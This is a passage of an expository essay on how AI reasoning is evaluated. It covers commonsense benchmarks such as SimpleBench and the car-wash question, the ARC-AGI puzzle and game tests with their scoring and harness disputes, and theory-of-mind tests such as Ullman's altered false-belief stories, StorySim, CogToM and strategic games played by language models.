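The filter has two weaknesses. It removes only the cues that show up in one model's summaries, and a later model may use others. It also cannot distinguish a shortcut from the ability being tested. If RoBERTa had really learned that big things do not fit into small ones, its summary might contain the right answer, and a simple classifier could extract it. The filter would then discard a good question. Training on WinoGrande also helped one version of RoBERTa score 90.1% on the original challenge.

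### Questions written to trip language models

SimpleBench takes another approach, starting from mistakes that language models make and people mostly do not. It has just over 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and verbal tricks. One published example describes how many ice cubes someone drops into a frying pan each minute, with some arithmetic about averages, and test-takers must work out how many whole cubes are left at the end. The answer is none, because the pan is hot enough to fry an egg and the ice melts.

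OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 41.7%, according to an early version of the SimpleBench page. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from late 2025, scored 76.4%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable scored 81.9% in 2026, just below the human average of 83.7%. That title is now out of date, as the website Tabbit lists two scores above the human average, 86.6% for the newer Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro.

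The human average comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each. Even if we treat their 225 answers as independent, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and differences between the nine people would widen it, so none of the 2026 scores is clearly above or below human level. But that uncertainty is far too small to explain the rise from 41.7%, so models have become much better at these questions.

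In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that the company Opper AI put the question to 53 models, and most of them also recommended walking.

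*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes the models' wrong answers to salience bias. The question states the distance, 50 metres, which strongly suggests walking, but leaves the reader to infer that the car has to be brought along. In the paper's examples, Gemini and DeepSeek answered the more common question of whether to walk or drive a short distance. They gave several sensible reasons to walk, and one answer allowed for driving only if the person had trouble walking.

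Models that got the car wash question wrong did not necessarily lack the knowledge to answer it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with instructions to work through the situation and the task before recommending an action. With these instructions alone, the model said to drive in 100 out of 100 trials and noted each time that the car had to be at the car wash. The experimenters then placed the same instructions inside two longer sets of instructions like those in commercial products. The model said to drive in 0 of 20 trials with one set and 6 of 20 with the other.

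In psychologists' terms, the model had the competence, but its performance depended on the surrounding text. Under the longer instructions, six of its answers were to drive, but only two of those mentioned the need for the car. A test that scored only the final answer would have counted all six as common sense.

The car wash question also shows that a high score on one commonsense benchmark may predict little about how a model handles another kind of question. Models had reached near-human scores on most of the older benchmarks before anyone asked it. In a Winograd schema, the machine chooses between two named candidates for what a pronoun refers to, so the schema already points to what matters. Everyday problems often leave the decisive fact unstated and include irrelevant ones. Success with pronouns was therefore poor evidence that models would notice a missing car, though it was good evidence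 that they would follow who did what in ordinary text, which they now do very well.

SimpleBench comes closer, because many of its questions hide the decisive fact among distractions. But its standard instructions encourage the model to reason before answering, as Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes. Someone who asks for advice about a car wash seldom adds such instructions, so a high score may overstate how well a model answers casual questions.

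A single question is also an unreliable test. Thousands of people have discussed this one online, so any model trained since February 2026 may have the answer in its training data. A better test would use many new questions with the same structure and include human participants, since a hurried person might also say "walk".

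## Puzzles built to measure abstraction: the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, proposed a set of puzzles that he intended to be new to every person or machine that took them. He called the set the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Later versions are called ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.

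### Intelligence as efficiency

If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its developers may have written the knowledge in by hand or trained it on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet argues that developers can increase a system's skill as much as they like in these ways without making it any better at handling a new problem.

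He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. Roughly, his formula weighs how far the system had to generalise against how much knowledge and experience it used, and averages the result over a range of tasks. If two systems reach the same skill after the same amount of practice, the one that started with less knowledge counts as more intelligent.

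Chollet does not claim that this is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

On this definition, a comparison between a person and a machine is fair only if both start with similar knowledge. Chollet designed ARC to require only core knowledge, such as basic expectations about objects and number. He left out language, pictures of cats and learned symbols such as arrows. ARC tests whether a solver can use core knowledge to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

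### How a puzzle works

Each ARC task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. The solver builds the answer from scratch, including its size, and a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

In one of Chollet's examples, the input contains a red shape and a blue shape with a gap between them. In the output, the red shape has moved across the gap and touches the blue one, which has not moved. To solve this, a person has to see the coloured cells as two objects, notice which one moved, and realise that it stopped because it touched the other. The rule "move three cells to the right" might fit one pair of grids, but it would fail on a pair with a wider gap.

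Language models usually receive the grids as digits, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red and so on. In a simplified one-row version, the input 2 2 0 0 0 1 would become 0 0 0 2 2 1. The choice of digits is arbitrary, but it turned out to matter.

Chollet wrote 1,000 tasks and kept 200 of them private. He wanted a test that nobody could practise for, so he recommended avoiding tasks for which developers could generate new examples at will. He also admitted that ARC might contain shortcuts and that no one had yet shown that ARC scores predicted success at anything else.

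### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 scored 53.5% with a neural network that kept training during the test. In December 2024, a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% on a new set of 100 tasks. Computing cost close to $5,000 per task, according to Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*.

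Compared with people, o3 was probably better than most, but not better than a few good solvers combined. In Chollet's original check, every task was solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. But Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that the average person scored only 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

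Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop had by then founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contests. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids but has rules that take several steps. The Foundation tested more than 400 untrained people to make sure humans could solve every task. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, compared with about 30 for a task in the first version.

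o3 scored 3% on the new version, as Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* in May 2025. By the end of that year's contest, the best entry had reached 24% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%, ARC Prize reported. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

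### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The designers also avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". Players have to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it.

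The score measures how many actions a system needs compared with people:

1. Ten members of the public try each game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among those who finished it, all of them playing for the first time.
2. The scorers divide this baseline by the system's own number of actions and square the result. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%.
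3. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Systems get only limited extra credit for beating the human baseline.
4. The final score is the average over all the games.

A system that matched people on the first three of five levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40%, for that game. If it used twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score only 10%. A system can therefore score very low despite partial success. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not lower the score, because only moves in the game count.

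The Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Then GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

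### What the adapted setup changed

Those scores come from the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. ARC Prize also ran Astra in an adapted setup that kept the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when the game got long. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for announcing an "AGI era" based on the higher score. OpenAI says that its own products use the same two settings, and that they raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, and says that a future AGI should manage with the standard setup.

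The adapted setup gives the model a better memory, which seems fair, since a person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. The extra memory helped Astra on nearly all of the private games. Before launch, researchers at Duke University had built software around Claude Opus 4.6 with a few known games in mind. That tailored help did not carry over between games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

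With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games, but it says this proved wrong for the best models. Astra was still more expensive than people. Its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

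### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid does not show how the solver found it. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Its 480 test items cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Mitchell (2023) reported in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that OpenAI's GPT-4 was still far behind people on these puzzles, and that its version for images did even worse.

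In their later study, which will appear at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to give both the answer and the rule behind it. The researchers then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often and take the second smallest of them. This gave the right answer, although the rule has nothing to do with the middle.

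With the grids written as digits, o3 got about 76% of the answers right, slightly more than the 73% people got with pictures. But according to Mitchell, when the models answered correctly, they stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. The models' rules mentioned cells, rows and numbers more often than people's did, and objects and shapes less often.

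The 90% figure for people is uncertain because it excludes about 19% of their correct answers, for which the rule was missing or too unclear to judge. People also saw colours where the models were given digits, which may have led the models to number rules that people had no chance to find. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would do the same. The comparison still shows that a correct answer was weaker evidence of the intended abstraction in these models than in people.

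When the models received pictures, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 gave the right grid only 29.2% of the time, even when it could write programs to analyse the image, but it stated the intended rule 40% of the time. Gemini gave the right grid 5.8% of the time and the intended rule 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they sometimes found the rule but still got the grid wrong. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' competence when they worked with digits and understated it when they worked with pictures.

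### Using one rule in five ways

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do more than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, also accepted for NeurIPS 2026, tested five other uses of the rules in ARC-AGI-1. For each task, a model had to:

- write a computer program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
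- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

They ran the same tests on 50 new puzzles of their own, which they judged somewhat harder than those in ARC-AGI-1. The table compares success on the usual ARC task with success on all five uses of the same rule.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1, usual task | ARC-AGI-1, all five uses | New puzzles, usual task | New puzzles, all five uses |
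|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Much of these drops comes simply from requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one. A model with an 85% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks that it had already passed. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different uses, and in 20.2% of trials with a single use repeated five times. Repetition alone therefore accounted for most of the failures, and variety added some more.

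The paper also reports that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. By its counts, models that had written a correct program still failed to make up a valid new pair about 16% of the time, and failed to work backwards about 10% of the time. When a model's program was right but its answer on another use of the rule was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time on ARC-AGI-1. This figure is less informative, because a wrong answer will usually conflict with a right program.

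These gaps are real, but each test took place in a fresh conversation, so the model could not look back at its program. The researchers also ran most models with little reasoning effort. They did not test people on the five uses, and people might fail some of them too, especially writing a program.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found similar unevenness in freely downloadable models. They generated 1,600 new ConceptARC puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Models did well when the rule depended on position, such as finding the centre, and worst when they had to count, put things in order or judge whether things were the same.

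### Abstraction or preparation

The scores may have risen because models became better at abstraction, or because developers trained them for these tests. There is good evidence of such training on the first two versions. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the usual ARC colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

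Beger and colleagues also replaced the digits with symbols such as & and %, which should make no difference to someone who understands the puzzle. GPT-5.2 did substantially worse with the symbols on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

The Foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check its answers and train on the reasoning that worked. In 2019, Chollet had hoped to rule out this kind of practice. Such training would help explain why a model could do so well on ARC and still rely on the digits.

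But practising differs from memorising answers, since the official scores come from puzzles that developers have not seen. People who practise puzzles also get better at new ones. Mondorf and colleagues found signs of abstraction inside their models. The models represented tasks in similar ways when the tasks involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even if the rules were otherwise quite different.

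ARC-AGI-3 provides stronger evidence that models can form abstractions. Its designers deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, and Astra had to discover each game's rules as it played. Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. Developers could have trained models on similar games of their own, and the Foundation cannot rule this out by keeping its games private. But a model that had practised on other games would still need to work out the new ones, and Astra usually did so in fewer moves than people.

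I think both explanations are partly right. Training for the tests probably inflated the scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to explain without some real ability to infer and use new rules. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of ordinary life.

The ARC-AGI-3 score does not establish whether Astra is intelligent in Chollet's sense, because it counts only the moves a system makes in the game, while his definition also counts everything the system learned beforehand. Developers do not publish enough about their training data for anyone to calculate that earlier learning. Since language models learn from far more text than a person could ever read, they are probably still much less efficient learners than people, even when they need fewer moves to win.

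## Theory-of-mind tests given to language models

The ARC puzzles involve only shapes and rules, but psychologists have separate tests for reasoning about people. Many of these are very short stories followed by a question, so language models can take them almost unchanged. Researchers have given models a great many of these tests since 2023.

### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983 to find out the age at which children understand that other people can be wrong. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child being tested has to say where Sally will look for the marble.

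The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble and still believes it is where she left it. The child knows where it really is and has to set that knowledge aside. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that children start to manage this between about four and six. Younger children tend to say that Sally will look in the box.

The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If she had watched Anne move the marble, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble is, without thinking about Sally.

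Another classic version uses a container with unexpected contents. A child opens a crayon box, finds sweets inside, and then has to say what someone who has not looked inside will think it contains. The right answer is crayons.

### The first results

In a 2024 study, Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models tasks of both kinds. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

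In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside. Kosinski gave the models unfinished sentences about Sam and recorded the probability they assigned to each possible next word. When the sentence described what Sam would see on opening the bag, GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, gave "popcorn" a probability of 100%. When it described what she believed was in the bag, the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. The model could not have produced both answers by always picking the same item from the story.

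Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone building it in, or the tests psychologists had used for decades did not measure it.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues published a broader comparison of people and models on tests of several social skills. GPT-4 performed at or above the human level on false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests, such as remarking that a room is cold to get someone to close the window. But many of the test items came from earlier studies, and critics pointed out that GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. Zhuang Chen and colleagues wrote their questions from scratch, and Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below people on every task. Earlier exposure to test items may therefore explain why GPT-4 seemed to equal people, but it cannot explain all of its success.

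### Ullman's altered stories

The psychologist Tomer Ullman responded to an early version of Kosinski's paper with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), in which he made four variations of each of two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. The first story was the one about Sam and the popcorn. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and John comes home. GPT-3.5 had correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket.

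After each change, the character has no good reason to hold the false belief. The table shows the belief GPT-3.5 attributed to the character and the probability it assigned to that answer.

| Story | Change | Belief according to GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | Chocolate, 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam cannot read | Chocolate, 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend whom Sam trusts has told her it is popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
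| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate, 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | The first container, 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | On the basket, 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | In the basket, 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | In the basket, 99% |

In the last and simplest change, Mark put the cat in the box, so he should think it is there. Ullman suggests that the model may have learned from the many Sally and Anne stories in its training data that somebody always looks in the wrong place.

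The model's answers also depended on details unrelated to Sam or John. When the bag was transparent and GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam loved eating, it answered "popcorn". An early draft of Ullman's paper reported "chocolate" for the same sentence. The difference apparently came from an extra space he had typed in the middle of the story.

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should count for more than a high average. Suppose a machine answers a hundred easy multiplication questions correctly, such as 5 × 5, but cannot do 213 × 261. Its average is over 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learned to multiply.

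Natalie Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after testing models on a wide range of theory-of-mind tasks. Models that passed the standard items failed on altered ones, and the team attributed the models' success on the standard items to shallow shortcuts. The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

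Ullman also rejects the choice Kosinski offered, arguing that a test can be valid for children but not for machines. We have independent reasons to think that children have minds much like ours and have not read thousands of similar stories. Similarly, we would ignore a recorded message telling us to have a nice day, but it would be rude to ignore a person who said the same words and meant them.

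### Whether the altered stories are fair

Ullman assumed that people would find his changes to the stories trivial. When Strachan and colleagues tested this assumption, people also did worse on altered stories than on the originals. Ullman and two coauthors accept this result in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), but add that the models still did significantly worse than people.

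They also accept that an altered story can test more than theory of mind. To answer the question about the transparent bag, a reader has to know what "transparent" means and connect it with what Sam can see. A person or model might fail at that step and still understand that beliefs can be false.

Wording can also mislead, because readers expect every detail in a story to be there for a reason, whereas a child watching a scene acted out with dolls decides what to pay attention to. Hu and colleagues imagine a version of the transparent bag story in which Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. A reader might reasonably take this detail as a hint that Sam has to rely on the label.

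In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent bag story a little at a time, so that each version tested one possible explanation for the models' failures. Models often failed because they did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside. When the story spelled this out, many of the errors disappeared, according to Keller and Eisenmann. In those cases the models could represent Sam's belief but lacked this piece of common sense about seeing.

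This explanation works well for transparent containers, but it doesn't cover the story in which Sam wrote the false label herself. It also doesn't cover the story about Mark and the cat, which requires no knowledge of materials or eyesight. However, the cat story says that John and Mark do not know what happened while they were away, which could mislead a hurried reader into treating them as equally ignorant. The altered stories are good evidence that GPT-3.5 was unreliable at working out beliefs, but weaker evidence that it couldn't do so at all.

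### New stories for newer models

Ullman's stories have been online since 2023, so a recent model may have learned the right answers to them. He anticipated this problem and apologised to future researchers in a footnote. Hu and colleagues call it "training away". Developers or users correct a model's published failures one by one, and its scores rise even if it has gained no general ability.

One solution is to generate new stories by computer. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) describes a program called StorySim that moves characters between rooms, mostly at random, but ensures that one of them misses an important move. For example, Bob sees Alice go to room 3, and later, out of his sight, she goes to room 5. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is. Twelve students answered 50 such questions each and got 96% right.

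Getachew and Saparov first gave the original Sally and Anne story to GPT-4 and to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both got it right every time. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%, so the familiar story had made the models look more capable than they were.

The team then lengthened the stories to 100 events and asked about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, scored only nine percentage points higher than GPT-4. The reasoning model o3-mini had the best average over four kinds of belief task but did worst of all on beliefs about beliefs. It often named the first room where the characters had met.

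Other errors had less to do with beliefs. GPT-4 often replied that it did not have enough information. R1 often wrote so much reasoning that it reached its length limit before giving an answer.

As a control, Getachew and Saparov asked where Alice went when she was in the same room as Bob and Charlie. This question has the same answer as the belief question but does not mention anyone's thoughts. Every model they compared did better on it. The control question is easier because it specifies which moment to look for, but someone who understands beliefs should be able to work out which moment matters, so the gap is still informative.

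### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute arises because the question is ambiguous. Researchers can ask whether a model infers the same beliefs and desires from someone's behavior as people do, or whether it makes those inferences in the same way. The studies on both sides could be right, because those that credit models with theory of mind mostly show that their answers match people's, while those that deny it mostly use altered stories as evidence that the models reach those answers differently.

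They use a robot and the mirror test to show that the two questions can have different answers. Psychologists put a red mark on a child's or an animal's forehead and see whether it touches its forehead when it looks in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but its success would be no reason to doubt the test when children take it.

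The computation a model would have to match is harder to specify, because psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states. One proposal is that people have a rough theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and use it to work backward from actions to beliefs and desires. Suppose you think a colleague is equally likely to want coffee or tea. She has a 90% chance of going to the café if she wants coffee, and a 30% chance if she wants tea. If you then see her go to the café, the probability that she wants coffee rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%.

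Other psychologists think that people imagine what they would decide in the other person's position, or that they read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. A model could match one of these accounts and not the others.

Hu and colleagues prefer tests of computation to tests of behaviour, and they recommend changing the situation while keeping the underlying principle the same. In the AGENT benchmark, for example, a system can learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit. The test then shows a character going through a hole in a barrier instead of walking round it. A system should predict this if it has learned that people avoid needless effort, but not if it has learned only about bridges. Researchers have also begun to look for representations of belief inside the models.

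### CogToM and its 46 kinds of task

False beliefs are only one part of theory of mind. In January 2026, Tong, Yue and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions in Beijing published *CogToM*, a much broader benchmark. It has 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of task that the team adapted or invented. They tested 22 models, and the oldest, from 2023, got roughly half the questions right. The best, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored over 80%.

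Performance varied greatly by type of task. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language such as sarcasm and white lies. Scores on questions about knowledge and belief varied widely between models, and models scored roughly 15 points lower on questions about beliefs about beliefs than on those about simple false beliefs. On questions about what another person can see, the median score was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

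The table gives the average score across models for five tasks. It also shows how often two human annotators independently chose the same answer.

| Task | What the question asks | Models' average score | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple desires | Whether someone returns to a plan after an interruption | about 95% | 100% |
| Reader's knowledge | How to explain something to readers who know more or less about it | over 70% | 86% |
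| Different tastes | What food to hand someone whose tastes differ from yours | about 60% | 100% |
| Missing sense | What someone would mistake an object for if they could not see it, for example | about 50% | 71% |
| Opposite view | Which picture someone sees on the far side of a die | under 30% | 94% |

The human figures help to distinguish questions that are hard for models from questions that are unclear. The annotators often disagreed about the missing sense, so that question may have been unclear. But they always agreed on the question about different tastes. In one example, Ayaka tries several foods and likes only the broccoli, while you like cookies and dislike broccoli. When she asks for more food, you should give her broccoli. Developmental psychologists use this task because toddlers can pass it.

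Tong and colleagues also arranged some of the tasks in the order children learn them, and many models did better on the ones children learn later. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about hidden emotions but 62% on a task about whether someone knows something from having seen it. The researchers compare this with Moravec's paradox, since the models did worse on basic perceptual tasks than on sophisticated social ones. They suggest that models learned about emotions from the large amount people have written about them.

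That is plausible for emotions, but the poor scores on what others can see have another likely cause. The models were instructed to give only the letter of their answer, with no reasoning. In the question about the die, each of six pictures stands for a number, and the numbers on opposite sides add up to seven. The model has to convert a picture to a number, subtract it from seven and convert the result back to a picture, without writing anything down. Many people would want to do that on paper. The test therefore shows what models can do immediately, and reasoning models might do much better if they were allowed to reason.

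GPT-5.1 also wrote most of the questions and was one of the models tested. People checked every item, and an expert revised or discarded those on which the annotators disagreed with GPT-5.1's answer. This could still favour GPT-5.1, because its errors were more likely to be reviewed. However, an open Qwen model did about as well or better.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

Most of these tests require the model only to say what a character believes. People use this knowledge mainly to decide what to do. For example, if a meeting has moved from three o'clock to two and a colleague has not heard, you could correctly say that she thinks it is at three and still forget to tell her about the change.

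In 2023, Pei Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 could keep track of what characters believed but had trouble working out what action those beliefs called for. Yuling Gu and colleagues designed the SimpleToM benchmark in 2024 to measure this gap. In StorySim, every model got its lowest score on the task that required reasoning about a character's goals.

Unlike a question such as "What does she believe?", a request for advice does not indicate that beliefs matter, so the model has to detect unprompted that someone has missed something. Models had trouble with the question about walking to the car wash for a similar reason, because it left the decisive fact unstated. They may be able to work out what people believe but not do so unless something prompts them to.

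But stating a belief is not always easier than predicting an action. In Ullman's story about Mark and the cat, GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket, but only a 54% probability that he would look there. Its prediction of his action was much closer to the truth than its statement of his belief. A person who derived the action from the belief would not usually give such different answers. GPT-3.5 seems to have completed each sentence separately, without basing both on the same representation of Mark's belief.

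### Games that depend on predicting an opponent

Games provide a stricter test because a player has to act on a prediction in every round, and the score shows whether it worked. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two such games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. "Mentalization" means using theory of mind, here to guide one's own choices. They tested 251 people and 2,099 model "agents", which were separate runs of a few language models and so varied much less than 2,099 people would.

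In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, and the opponent is an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by working when the employer inspects and shirking otherwise. Each session lasted 150 rounds. The employer was a computer program, though the human players thought it was another person. The program tracked how often the employee worked and accounted for what the employee would probably expect it to do.

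In some sessions, the model received an extra instruction to predict the employer's choice before making its own. The table shows the average earnings per round.

| Player | Standard instructions | With a prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |
| People | about 27 | not tested |

GPT-4.1 did about as well as people when given the extra instruction, and GPT-5 did so without it. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it may already have been making predictions before it chose.

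Sohail and colleagues think that the instruction helped by improving the models' reasoning about the opponent. GPT-4.1's results fit this explanation, since it predicted the employer's choices better than chance. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, although both models earned much more than they had under the standard instructions. Under those instructions, DeepSeek had worked in only 1.4% of rounds, and an employee who works so rarely is easy to catch. Some of its improvement probably came just from varying its choices.

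### How the players were choosing

The researchers then tried to infer how each group was making its choices. They compared the choices with several mathematical strategies:

- Reward learning repeats choices that have paid well and ignores the opponent.
- Fictitious play estimates how likely the employer is to inspect and chooses the best reply. If the estimate is 50% and the learning rate is 0.3, one inspection raises it to 65%, because 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.
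- Influence play also considers how the player's own choices affect what the opponent expects. An employee might work for a few rounds so that the employer relaxes, and then shirk.

Influence play predicted people's choices best. It was also the best fit for GPT-5, and for GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they made a prediction first. With standard instructions, reward learning was the best fit for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek.

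The strategy that best fits a player's choices, out of several tested, can still describe them poorly. In simulations of reward learning, DeepSeek worked in 66% of rounds, compared with 1.4% for the real model. Simulations of influence play reproduced people's behaviour well, including how often they worked and switched and how much they earned. They also reproduced GPT-5's work rate and earnings, but GPT-5 switched in 53% of rounds and its simulation in 43%. GPT-5 therefore played somewhat like people, but the evidence that it used the same strategy is weaker than the equal earnings suggest.

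### Rock-paper-scissors against deeper opponents

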